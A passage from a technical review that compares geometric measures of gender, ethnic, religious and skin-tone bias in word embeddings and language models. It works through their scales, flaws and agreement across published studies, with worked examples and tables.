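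Dividing by the standard deviation gives *d* a fixed range, but it also removes the size of the bias. Suppose two scientific words both score 0.02 and two artistic words both score −0.02. The averages differ by 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.02, and *d* is 2, the maximum. If the scientific words instead score 0.3 and 0.1 and the artistic words −0.1 and −0.3, the averages are ten times as far apart, but *d* falls to 1.79 because the words within each set differ more. *d* is highest when all the words within each set have the same score, however small the difference between the sets.

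With one word in each target set, *d* is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to make "door" score as more male than "curtain" when the context words were "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female when they were "woman" and "man", with the maximum effect size each time. They describe both results as highly significant, with *p*-values of zero. But the permutation test shuffles the targets between the sets, and two words allow only two arrangements, so the *p*-value can be only 0 or 0.5. The example shows that *d* is meaningless for single words. It is weaker evidence against the test as normally used, with eight or more words in each set, although the reversal between the two pairs of context words reflects a real difference in the vectors.

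An effect size of zero does not prove neutrality either. If one of the two scientific words and one of the two artistic words score 0.2 and the others score 0, the averages are equal and *d* is zero, although half of the words lean towards group A. If all four score 0.2, the standard deviation is zero and *d* is undefined.

Schröder and colleagues used job titles in DistilBERT, a small contextual model, to show the effect of spread. With a short list of titles, the scores of stereotypically male and female jobs separated cleanly. With a longer list, the two sets of scores overlapped slightly, yet the effect size was higher. In GPT, an early model from OpenAI, the two sets had similar scores and the effect size was low, so large differences in *d* were still informative. They concluded that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot measure how strong it is.

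### Measures of another kind

Mean average cosine (MAC), which Manzini and colleagues introduced in 2019 for comparing more than two groups, involves no subtraction between groups. It is the average of 1 − cos(x, a) over the context words of each group, averaged again over the groups and the targets. For one target and two groups,

MAC(x) = 1 − (average cosine with A + average cosine with B) / 2.

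The mean-cosine difference depends on the gap between these two averages, while MAC depends on their sum. If each side has one context word with a vector of length one, a + b and a − b are at right angles, so MAC measures a component of the target that doesn't affect the mean-cosine difference. In the worked example, "nurse" has cosines of 0.936 with "she" and 0.600 with "he", which give a mean-cosine difference of 0.336 and a MAC of 0.232. Its mirror image, at (0.96, −0.28), has the two cosines swapped, so its mean-cosine difference is −0.336, but its MAC is also 0.232.

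Schröder and colleagues show that if "she" and "he" pointed in opposite directions, every word would have a MAC of 1, the supposedly fair value, however close it was to either pronoun. They also show that if the pronouns are not opposite, a word exactly midway between them gets some other value and appears biased. MAC can indicate that a word is close to words for people in general, but not which group it is closer to.

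A neighbourhood metric compares the groups by counting the target's neighbours from each. *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2019) selects the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the vocabulary, finds which of these are nearest to the target, and calculates the proportion from each group. A value of 0.5 means an even mix. The result depends on the positions of hundreds of other words, so no formula can derive it from the target's cosines with "she" and "he" alone.

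A three-dimensional example shows how much the mean-cosine difference and the neighbourhood metric can disagree. Let the first dimension be the bias direction, and suppose that "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" also share a large value in the second dimension, and "engineer", "mechanic" and "carpenter" in the third. Setting the first dimension to zero for all six words makes every mean-cosine difference zero. The nearest neighbours of "nurse" are still "receptionist" and "librarian", and if the earlier ranking had classed these as female, the neighbourhood metric remains far from 0.5. Schröder and colleagues note that the remaining cluster may be a trace of gender or a difference between types of work that merely coincides with gender, so the example doesn't settle which measure is right.

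### Comparability and trustworthiness

Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for a measure that is to quantify bias. It is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values are the same whatever the context words, so that a change of model or word list does not change the scale. It is trustworthy if it takes its neutral value only when every target is equally similar, on average, to each group. Their verdicts, with MAC and SAME from the 2021 paper, are:

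| Measure | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| mean-cosine difference of one word | no | yes |
| WEAT effect size | yes | no |
| Direct Bias | yes | no |
| MAC | no | no |
| SAME | yes | yes |

The mean-cosine difference fails on comparability because its maximum is |â − b̂|, which depends on the attribute sets. It is trustworthy almost by definition, since a word counts as neutral if its two average cosines are equal, and the score is the difference between them. It would not be trustworthy under the co-occurrence definition of Ethayarajh and colleagues. The standard for sets of words is also very strict, since a single word with a score of 0.001 makes the whole set biased. Almost no word in real embeddings scores exactly zero, so in practice the requirement rules out measures in which opposite biases cancel, but does not establish how large a score should be cause for concern.

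Schröder and colleagues call comparability in this sense a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because two scales with the same end points can still differ in between. The cosine of two random directions in *n* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.14 in 50 dimensions and 0.06 in 300. A SAME score of 0.1 could therefore be unremarkable in a 50-dimensional embedding and notable in a 300-dimensional one. Real word vectors are not random, but the example shows why dividing by |â − b̂| does not by itself make scores from two embeddings comparable.

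In the 2021 paper, Schröder and colleagues tested the measures on models with known biases. They assigned each of 258 occupations a probability of going with a male pronoun and wrote sentences whose pronouns followed these probabilities, such as "the [occupation] enjoyed his lunch". They then trained BERT further to predict the hidden pronouns in these sentences. They varied the average and spread of the probabilities to create 66 patterns of bias and trained five models on each, for a total of 330. They kept only the models that had learned the assigned probabilities reasonably well.

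The squared correlation within each model between the occupations' bias scores and the gender proportions in the training sentences averaged about 0.4 for the mean-cosine difference. It was the same for SAME, because within one model the two scores differ only by a constant factor. It was about 0.1 for Direct Bias and about zero for MAC. The principal component used by Direct Bias was on average 11 degrees from the average direction in models where Direct Bias did about as well as SAME, and 18 degrees in models where it did clearly worse. This supports the algebraic explanation, although such a small difference in angle may not explain the whole gap. The results for the mean-cosine difference also varied widely between models, and a model's predictions of which pronoun fills a blank recovered the training bias much better than any cosine score did.

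To test comparability, Schröder and colleagues compared the five models that shared each pattern of bias, since the spread of scores across occupations should have been the same in all five. The average relative difference was 0.150 for the mean-cosine difference, 0.121 for SAME and 0.306 for Direct Bias, against 0.096 for the direct test with pronouns. Normalising therefore helped a little. But all 330 models came from the same original BERT, so |â − b̂| probably varied less among them than it would among unrelated embeddings, where the correction should matter more. None of these experiments used static vectors, so the correlations might be higher or lower in word2vec or GloVe, although the identities hold for any vectors.

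### What the subtraction discards

A word with average cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two groups has the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.0, although the first is closely tied to both groups and the second to neither. The two words have the same component along â − b̂ and differ only in directions that don't affect the score. SAME, the cultural axis and the WEAT effect size omit the same information, and the effect size also subtracts the mean score of one set of targets from that of the other.

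Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) proposed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (*ML-EAT*), which reports the stages of the calculation separately at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 gives each set of targets its own effect size, the difference between its average cosines with groups A and B divided by the standard deviation across the context words. For a set with one word, this is the normalised single-word score of Caliskan and colleagues. Level 3 lists the average cosine and standard deviation for each of the four combinations of target set and context group.

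Wolfe and colleagues applied the test to the ten comparisons in the original WEAT paper, using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Four of them show what Level 1 leaves out:

| Targets, and context groups A and B | Effect size | First targets: cosine with A, B | Second targets: cosine with A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruments and weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.12, 0.16 |
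| young and old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| European-American and African-American names; pleasant, unpleasant (eight words each) | 1.28 | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| mathematics and arts; male, female | 1.05 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.24 |

Instruments are closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones, which is how most readers would interpret a large effect size. But old people's names are also closer to pleasant words, though less so than young people's names. African-American names have almost no similarity to either list. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too little about them, and that more representative text might reduce the measured bias. For mathematics and the arts, the effect size of 1.05 comes from two gaps of 0.01. Arts words are much closer than mathematical words to the male group (0.23 against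 0.10), but they are also closer to the female group, so the subtraction removes this difference.

Wolfe and colleagues use the Level 2 results to sort each comparison into one of nine patterns, according to whether each target set leans significantly towards A, B or neither. Five of the nine patterns occurred in the ten comparisons. The two target sets leaned significantly in opposite directions only for flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, and not in any of the comparisons about social groups.

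"Neither" needs careful interpretation because significance at Level 2 depends on the number of context words. Flowers had a significant effect size of 0.60 with 25 words in each group, but the slightly larger effect size of 0.63 for African-American names was not significant with eight. A non-significant result from eight words may only mean that the lists were too short to detect a lean.

The levels can also change how we read a historical trend. In vectors trained on books from each decade, the effect size for mathematics and the arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, as high as at any time since the 1920s. At Level 2, the arts leaned significantly female in every decade from the 1810s to the 1930s, but neither subject leaned significantly either way from the 1940s on, so the rise alone doesn't show that an old stereotype returned. In the 1990s, mathematics had a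 male lean of 0.38 and the arts a female lean of 0.18, both small by the usual convention.

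## Do different geometric measures agree on the same vectors?

Valentini and colleagues claim that similar measures give similar results, and they apply this claim to metrics from Bolukbasi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, Kozlowski and colleagues, and a 2020 study by Jones and colleagues. As evidence they cite the study by Garg and colleagues, which tested only one of these four metrics. Garg and colleagues compared their own relative norm distance with a version built on cosines. About other measures, Garg and colleagues noted only that their findings on gender replicated earlier work.

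Two measures can agree on the sign, order or size of words' bias scores. They agree on sign if both score "librarian" as leaning female, and on order if both score "nurse" as more female than "librarian". Listing the most female occupations of the 1920s requires agreement on order, while tracking a trend also requires agreement on size.

### Distance against cosine

Garg and colleagues scored lists of words by both formulas and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. They used the Google News vectors and skip-gram vectors trained on books and other texts from the 1990s:

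| Vectors | Words scored | Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | occupations | men, women | 0.998 |
| Google News | personality traits | men, women | 0.998 |
| 1990s texts | occupations | men, women | 0.997 |
| 1990s texts | personality traits | men, women | 0.994 |
| Google News | occupations | Whites, Asians | 0.973 |
| Google News | personality traits | Whites, Asians | 0.993 |
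| 1990s texts | occupations | Whites, Asians | 0.991 |
| 1990s texts | personality traits | Whites, Asians | 0.999 |

They concluded that the choice of similarity measure "is not important". That is right for these two formulas, and it almost had to be, because relative norm distance is nearly a rescaled mean-cosine difference plus a constant. The correlations confirm that the approximation is good for real words, but they don't show whether the conclusion extends to RIPA, a principal component or a count of neighbours, which all use the vectors in other ways.

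The lowest correlation, 0.973, leaves only about 5 per cent of the variance unshared. It comes from a comparison of surnames, and the formula may explain why it is the lowest. If one group of names is much more tightly clustered than the other, the formula divides a large constant by a sum of distances that differs from word to word. This adds variation unrelated to the score, which matters most when the scores are close together.

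The ethnic half of the table has only one contrast, between 20 White and 20 Asian surnames. Garg and colleagues excluded Black Americans because their procedure for choosing distinctive surnames produced almost the same list for Black as for White Americans, and most people with those names were White. They also studied Hispanic and Russian surnames and words for Islam and Christianity, but left them out of this comparison. The two formulas are nearly identical whatever the subject, so the missing groups would probably have given high correlations too. But a high correlation would not have made the overlapping surnames a valid measure of associations with Black Americans, since both formulas would have used the same unsuitable list.

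### Three rules for gender

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, compared formulas that differ more. They trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on three corpora: a year of posts from Reddit's AskScience forum, a year of posts from its AskHistorians forum, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained each combination of algorithm and corpus with 32 random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), producing 192 embeddings.

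In each embedding, they scored words against 23 gender base pairs using three measures. The first was the mean-cosine difference with a single word per group. The second was RIPA, which keeps the length of the target vector. The third was a neighbourhood metric, which takes the target's 100 nearest neighbours, subtracts the number that lean female from the number that lean male, and divides by 100. It uses the mean-cosine difference to decide which way each neighbour leans. The targets ranged from a list of 76 occupations to the whole vocabulary of each corpus.

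Du and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares the variation between the items measured with the disagreement between repeated measurements of the same item. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Across random seeds, most words and most base pairs scored above 0.6 under every rule. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, only one of the 10,000 common words tested (0.01 per cent) fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary, so rare words need more caution. The choice of rule accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in consistency across seeds, so no rule was noticeably noisier than the others.

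Across the three rules, on the other hand, the coefficients were mostly low. Random training noise cannot be the main cause, because Du and colleagues had averaged the scores over all 32 seeds before comparing the rules. They concluded that the rules "may measure very different aspects" of gender bias. Yet the Pearson correlations they report for target words are high:

| Rules compared | Pearson correlation |
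|---|---|
| mean-cosine difference and RIPA | 0.923 |
| mean-cosine difference and neighbourhood metric | 0.897 |
| RIPA and neighbourhood metric | 0.836 |

### Correlation without agreement

Both results can be true, because a Pearson correlation ignores differences of scale and an intraclass correlation does not. Suppose two rules give three words these invented scores, where positive means female:

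| Word | Cosine rule | Neighbourhood rule |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| clerk | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| engineer | −0.10 | −0.60 |

The rules agree on every sign and on the order, and the Pearson correlation is exactly 1. With two rules, the version of the intraclass correlation that Du and colleagues used for this comparison comes to

ICC = 2 r σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where *r* is the Pearson correlation and the σ terms are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Here the second is six times the first, so the coefficient is 12/37, or 0.32, which counts as poor. Dividing the neighbourhood scores by six would raise it to 1.

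The real rules have different scales. The neighbourhood metric runs from −1 to 1 and can easily reach either end, while mean-cosine differences usually lie close to zero and RIPA values depend on vector length. Du and colleagues say that consistent rules should agree in "normalised magnitude", but their formulas don't put the scores on a common scale. If they used raw scores, some of the low agreement comes from these differences in scale.

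A second possible cause is how Du and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each target word. They compared the rules across the 23 base pairs, which tests whether the rules agree about which pairs make that word look most female, not about which words look most female. Suppose the pair she–he gives "nurse" 0.3 by one rule and 0.2 by another, while woman–man gives it 0.2 and 0.3. The two rules rank the pairs in opposite orders, so the coefficient for "nurse" is −1. Yet "nurse" averages 0.25 by both rules. If "engineer" has the same scores with a minus sign, it averages −0.25 by both, and the rules agree perfectly about the two words.

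This can't explain everything, because Du and colleagues also calculated a coefficient for each base pair by comparing the rules across words, and most of those coefficients were low too. A difference of scale is the more likely explanation for these low values, although scores from a single pair are also noisier than averages over 23 pairs.

The embedding algorithm explained 43 per cent of the variation in how well the rules agreed about a word. The corpus explained less than 3 per cent, and properties of the word, such as its frequency and number of senses, explained about 6 per cent. Skip-gram and GloVe can produce vectors of different lengths, and length directly affects only RIPA, so differences in length may explain part of the algorithm's effect. Agreement found in skip-gram vectors may not hold for GloVe vectors.

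Two rules can also correlate highly and still give many words opposite signs. If two sets of scores are normally distributed around zero with correlation *r*, the share of words with opposite signs is arccos(*r*)/180, with the angle in degrees. For 0.923 that is one word in eight, and for 0.836 it is nearly one in five. Real scores are not exactly normal, and most of the words that switch would have scores close to zero. The number of occupations that lean female could still differ noticeably between the rules, while the ten most female occupations stayed nearly the same.

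The neighbourhood metric classifies neighbours by their mean-cosine difference, so the correlation of 0.897 between the two measures does not independently confirm either one. The correlation with RIPA is better evidence. It shows that, at least for these gender pairs, keeping or discarding vector lengths usually changes the ranking of words very little. Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that WEAT overestimates associations. Correlations cannot settle this objection because it concerns the size of the result.

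### Ranking embeddings instead of words

In *WEFE*, a framework for comparing bias measures, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) tested whether the choice of measure affects which embedding ranks as least biased. They ran 25 tests (seven for gender, nine for ethnicity and nine for religion) on each of seven ready-made embeddings, including a Google News version from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed gender associations. For each kind of bias, they averaged the absolute scores and ranked the embeddings from least to most biased.

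The comparison used four measures. Two came from WEAT, the effect size and a raw score. The raw score adds up the mean-cosine differences of the words in each of two sets, then subtracts one total from the other. The third measure was relative norm distance. The fourth was relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB), which trains a classifier to separate two lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, and applies it to the words for each social group. RNSB measures how unevenly the predicted unpleasantness is distributed across those words, and a value of zero means it is equal for all of them.

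Badilla and colleagues found that the rankings tended to agree for gender, but much less for ethnicity and religion. Their published ranks give these Spearman correlations, which compare order only:

| Measures compared | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw WEAT, WEAT effect size | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| raw WEAT, relative norm distance | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| raw WEAT, RNSB | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
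| WEAT effect size, relative norm distance | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WEAT effect size, RNSB | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| relative norm distance, RNSB | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| average | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The correlations are clearly lower for religious and ethnic bias than for gender bias. Badilla and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers have concentrated on gender and designed most of the measures for it. But with only seven embeddings, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Three of the eighteen correlations do, and two of those compare raw WEAT with its own effect size.

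The embeddings also differed much less on religion than on gender. Raw WEAT scores for gender ranged from 0.16 to 0.90, so even a rough measure could separate the most biased embeddings from the least biased. For religion they ranged only from 0.84 to 1.18, and for ethnicity five of the seven lay between 0.46 and 0.53. When scores are this close, a small change in the formula can reorder them, even if the embeddings are about equally biased by every measure.

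The most serious problem concerns relative norm distance. It ranked the seven embeddings in exactly the same order for gender and for ethnicity, and for religion only two neighbours changed places. It would be odd if three different biases had almost the same ranking. The two Google News embeddings suggest an explanation:

| Test and measure | Original vectors | After removal of gender |
|---|---|---|
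| gender, raw WEAT | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| gender, relative norm distance | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| ethnicity, raw WEAT | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ethnicity, relative norm distance | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| religion, raw WEAT | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| religion, relative norm distance | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Removing gender should have little effect on associations with religion, and the WEAT score for religion barely changed. Relative norm distance nevertheless fell by 85 per cent, most likely because Bolukbasi and colleagues scale every vector to length one, which shortens the distances between long vectors but leaves all cosines unchanged. Garg and colleagues scale the vectors before measuring distances, but the formula in the WEFE paper doesn't include that step, so it partly measures vector length.

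If this is right, the table provides little evidence about whether cosines and distances disagree on religion, and weaker evidence that they agree on gender. The altered Google News vectors rank first for gender by both WEAT and relative norm distance. They rank first by WEAT because the gender associations are gone, but by relative norm distance at least partly because the vectors are short. RNSB may also be sensitive to vector length, because a classifier tends to give more extreme predictions for longer vectors. This could be why RNSB agrees best with relative norm distance.

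WEAT and relative norm distance would still differ with normalised vectors, because WEAT compares two lists of words and relative norm distance takes one list at a time. Suppose that words for science and words for the arts both lean male by 0.1. WEAT subtracts one lean from the other and gives zero, while relative norm distance gives a male lean for each list. An embedding with this pattern would rank among the least biased by WEAT and possibly among the most biased by relative norm distance, even though both measures worked correctly.

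Agreement on gender was also absent from a smaller comparison. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) applied the WEFE procedure to two English and two Hindi embeddings. WEAT gave the Google News vectors the highest gender bias of the four, and RNSB gave them the lowest. In fact the two measures ranked all four embeddings in exactly opposite orders:

| Embedding | WEAT | RNSB | Relative norm distance |
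|---|---|---|---|
| English, Google News | 0.638 | 0.0168 | 0.107 |
| English, from a translation system | 0.327 | 0.0186 | 0.066 |
| Hindi, ready-made | 0.273 | 0.0207 | 0.169 |
| Hindi, from a translation system | 0.182 | 0.0335 | 0.031 |

The exact reversal could be chance, since two unrelated rankings of four items are opposites one time in 24. The languages also require different word lists, which can change the scale of the scores, as Schröder and colleagues proved for the mean-cosine difference. Still, the reversal shows that the higher correlations for gender among seven English embeddings are not a general rule.

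Software now makes it easier to compare measures on the same vectors. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that runs six families of measures, including RIPA and mean average cosine, on the same embedding. The paper reports no new test of whether the measures agree, and it still describes their inputs and outputs as incompatible in most cases.

### Skin tone in emojis

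*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) studied emojis with different skin tones in one static model, emoji2vec, and four large language models. It used relative norm distance to compare hand-gesture emojis with emotionally neutral words, and WEAT and RNSB to test whether emojis of people in various roles have better or worse associations in one skin tone than in another. The relative norm distances therefore measure something different from the WEAT and RNSB scores.

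For the lightest and darkest tones, the results were:

| Model | Roles | WEAT effect size | Share of negative sentiment, light | Share of negative sentiment, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emoji2vec | 7 | −0.286 | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| Gemma | 82 | 1.610 | 0.164 | 0.175 |
| Llama | 82 | 1.220 | 0.126 | 0.236 |
| Mistral | 82 | −1.463 | 0.155 | 0.204 |
| Qwen | 82 | 1.659 | 0.071 | 0.296 |

A positive WEAT effect size means that the light emojis are closer to "good" emojis and the dark ones to "bad" emojis. The shares come from RNSB, which divides the negative sentiment for each role among five skin tones and the default yellow, so an even division would give each about 0.167. The two measures agree on direction for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, but for Mistral, WEAT favours dark emojis and RNSB favours light ones. Both measures are close to neutral for emoji2vec.

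The effect sizes show the direction of each difference but not its size. Each role has only one emoji in each skin tone, so every effect size is 2 or −2, as it was for "door" and "curtain". Li and colleagues averaged these values over the roles. With seven roles, every average for emoji2vec is an odd multiple of 2/7, as expected from averaging such values. The 1.610 for Gemma therefore means that the light emoji leaned further towards "good" than the dark one in 74 of the 82 roles. The count is 66 for Llama, 75 for Qwen and 11 for Mistral.

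This explains why Gemma and Qwen have nearly the same effect size but such different RNSB results. The dark emojis' share of negative sentiment exceeds the light emojis' share by 0.011 in Gemma and by 0.225 in Qwen, about twenty times as much. Similarly, emoji2vec reaches the maximum effect size of 2 for some pairs of tones whose shares differ by 0.01 or less.

The conflicting results for Mistral are harder to interpret. For WEAT, Li and colleagues used five "good" and five "bad" emojis, while RNSB uses a classifier trained on sentiment-labelled items, so good and bad may have meant different things in the two measures. A few roles with a large share of negative sentiment could also pull the RNSB average in one direction while most roles lean slightly in the other. The comparison included only one static model, with seven roles and no clear difference between light and dark, so the study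 adds little evidence about static embeddings.

### How far the agreement extends

For gender, there is good evidence that the measures order words similarly within one embedding. The mean-cosine difference and relative norm distance rank words almost identically when the vectors have length one, and RIPA gives a similar ranking across three corpora and two algorithms. The neighbourhood metric also gives a similar ranking, partly because of how it is defined. These measures should also agree on the sign of the score for clearly gendered words, but not reliably for words that score near zero. None of the studies supports comparing the raw sizes of scores from different formulas. Even for gender, the evidence on whether the measures rank whole embeddings similarly is weak and contradictory.

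For ethnicity, the only direct evidence about individual words is the comparison of White and Asian surnames, and it covers only distance and cosine. None of these studies compared RIPA or the neighbourhood metric with the mean-cosine difference on ethnic associations. RIPA may be hard to apply to surnames, because they do not come in natural pairs as "she" and "he" do. For a pair such as "african" and "european", the formula gives no special reason to expect trouble from the difference in frequency, though these studies did not test this. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, "european" is about 1.6 times as frequent as "african", a smaller gap than the one between "he" and "she".

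There is no word-by-word comparison for religion. The algebra still guarantees that distance and cosine match closely on normalised vectors, whatever the groups. For any other pair of measures, the only evidence is the WEFE rankings, which are too few and too affected by vector length to show whether the measures agree. The evidence for skin tone is similarly inconclusive, since the measures agree on direction in three language models and conflict in a fourth.

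Outside these categories the evidence is indirect. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared many combinations of embedding, word list and formula with surveys on seventeen dimensions, including age, goodness, strength and links to institutions such as medicine and the family. The match with the surveys depended more on the dimension than on the combination used to measure it. This suggests that the choice of formula matters less than the choice of dimension, but two formulas can match a survey equally well and still disagree about particular words.

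## One word or many in each group

Valentini and colleagues used a single word in each group, such as "she" and "he", to trace changes in the score to a particular word. In groups of eight, "she" has a weight of only one eighth in the female average. If its cosine with "nurse" rises by 0.08, the score of "nurse" rises by only 0.01, which small changes in the cosines of the other fifteen words could easily hide.

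The drawback of using one word per group is that the score also reflects that word's other meanings and associations. For example, "guy" is also a first name, and "mother" and "father" differ in their association with childcare as well as in gender. Researchers who want a general measure of gender therefore tend to use several words per group, so that these other influences average out. How well this works depends on how similar the base pairs are to one another.

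### What averaging does to the direction

Suppose there are *k* base pairs whose difference vectors all have length ℓ, and let ρ be the average cosine between the difference vectors of two different pairs. Multiplying out the square of their average, d̄, gives

|d̄|² = ℓ² × [ 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ ].

The term 1/k comes from each vector's product with itself, and the other term comes from its products with the other vectors. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 among the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues in the Google News vectors. With *k* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the average vector is √0.55, or about 0.74, times as long as a single pair's vector. Its average cosine with the individual pairs' vectors is also about 0.74, because the mean of the products d_i · d̄ is |d̄|², and dividing by the two lengths, |d̄| and ℓ, leaves |d̄| / ℓ.

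A cosine of 0.5 is high for word vectors. For 100,000 randomly chosen sets of four words, Zhang and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09. But a cosine of 0.5 is still an angle of 60 degrees, so if target words pointed in random directions, two base pairs at that angle would give scores of opposite sign to a third of them.

A simple model shows what averaging gains. Let each difference vector consist of a part that all pairs share and a part of its own, with the separate parts at right angles to one another. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the squared length of the rest by *k*. With ρ = 0.5:

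| Number of pairs | Length of the average (single pair = 1) | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain from averaging pairs comes from the first five or ten. If two researchers each chose ten different pairs of this kind, their average directions would have a cosine of 0.91, and they would disagree on the sign of about one randomly placed word in seven, compared with one in three if each used a single pair.

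The shorter average also shrinks the scores. A threshold set for single pairs, such as the standard deviation of 0.053 that Zhang and colleagues used, is therefore too high for a score averaged over ten pairs. This may partly explain why Lewis and Lupyan, with eight words per group, found a standard deviation of only 0.03, although they also used different vectors.

The model has two weak points. First, the difference vectors differ in length in practice. With normalised vectors, the she–he difference has length 0.88 and the woman–man difference 0.68, so she–he counts for more in the average. Second, the part they share may reflect more than gender. If the male word is more frequent in every pair, any effect of frequency is also shared, and averaging over more such pairs will not remove it.

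A longer list is better only if the extra words are reasonably good, because a poor pair can make the average worse. Suppose she–he has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction a researcher wants and gal–guy has a cosine of 0.3. If the two difference vectors have equal length and their components outside that direction are perpendicular to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.75, lower than the 0.9 for she–he alone.

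### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of base pair matters in the Google News vectors. They scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs separately, using the mean-cosine difference, RIPA and a neighbourhood metric based on 100 neighbours. They treated each pair as a judge who labels every profession male or female, and measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also varied the spelling of the words and compared the labels with words of known gender:

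| Test (kappa unless marked) | Mean-cosine difference | RIPA | Neighbourhood metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement among the ten pairs | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| changes of pair that moved a score by over one standard deviation | 69% | 66% | 71% |
| base pair in lower case or capitalised (She, He) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| profession in singular or plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| profession in lower case or all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
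| labels against the true sex of animal words | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| labels against stereotyped traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

A kappa of 0.45 among the ten pairs means that two pairs picked at random give opposite directions for at most 28 per cent of the professions. That is somewhat better than the third predicted for randomly placed words, but only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction under all ten pairs. By RIPA, "surgeon" leans male with she–he and female with woman–man. Changing the form of the target word can also reverse the direction. With she–he, the mean-cosine difference makes "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female.

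Some of these reversals matter little. Kappa gives a move from 0.001 to −0.001 the same weight as one from 0.2 to −0.2, and a profession that scores close to zero will change sign for almost any reason. The 69 per cent figure is meant to address this by counting only large movements, but it is hard to interpret. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores, each with the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues used as their threshold, would differ by more than that amount only 48 per cent of the time. The professions exceed this because their scores vary more than those of ordinary words, or because some pairs shift nearly all the professions' scores in one direction. Such a shift changes every score but not the ranking of the professions.

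With the base pair held fixed, the mean-cosine difference and RIPA agreed on the direction of bias with an average kappa of 0.83. If professions divide about evenly between male and female, the two formulas disagreed on 8 or 9 per cent of them, roughly a third of the disagreement between base pairs. The choice of base pair therefore mattered more than the choice between these two similar formulas. The difference was smaller for the most popular pairs, because the formulas agreed less on them, with a kappa of 0.69 for she–he and 0.64 for woman–man. The neighbourhood metric had average kappas of 0.48 and 0.49 with the other two measures, so switching to it changed the direction of bias for about as many professions as switching base pairs did.

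Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that RIPA is robust to changing the base pair when the two difference vectors are roughly the same, and gave man–woman and king–queen as an example. When Zhang and colleagues made that change, the bias scores of 91 of the 320 professions switched direction.

The tests against known gender used 26 animal words, such as "lioness" and "rooster", and 58 words for traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire listing what people considered desirable in a man or in a woman. No pair did well on both tests. By the mean-cosine difference, mother–father had the highest kappa for traits (0.45) but one of the lowest for animals (0.23). Woman–man did well on animals (0.54) but hardly better than chance on traits (0.07). Female–male was close to chance on both. With so few animals, a single word changes kappa by nearly 0.08, so small differences between pairs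 mean little. The contrast for mother–father makes sense, though, because traits such as "compassionate" probably appear more often in writing about parents than in writing about animals.

A difference vector can also contain much less information about gender than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues re-examined the analogy in which "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" leads to "homemaker". "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the starting point, and the answer will be some word close to "computer programmer", such as "homemaker", which has a cosine of 0.50 with it. By the same arithmetic, man is to "apple" as woman is to "apples". On 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, the man–woman difference gave the expected answer 22 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of the time for plurals. The analogy is therefore poor evidence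 of bias. This objection does not apply to the mean-cosine difference, which compares a word's similarity to two fixed words without searching for a neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the measures is robust enough to capture social bias reliably. Their experiments support this for one word per group, but they did not test the average of all ten pairs, which many researchers would use. They did find that pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed more often about the professions, which is an assumption of the argument for averaging. Psychologists call such agreement between test items internal consistency, one of the three kinds of reliability that Du and colleagues assessed.

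### Where the lists come from

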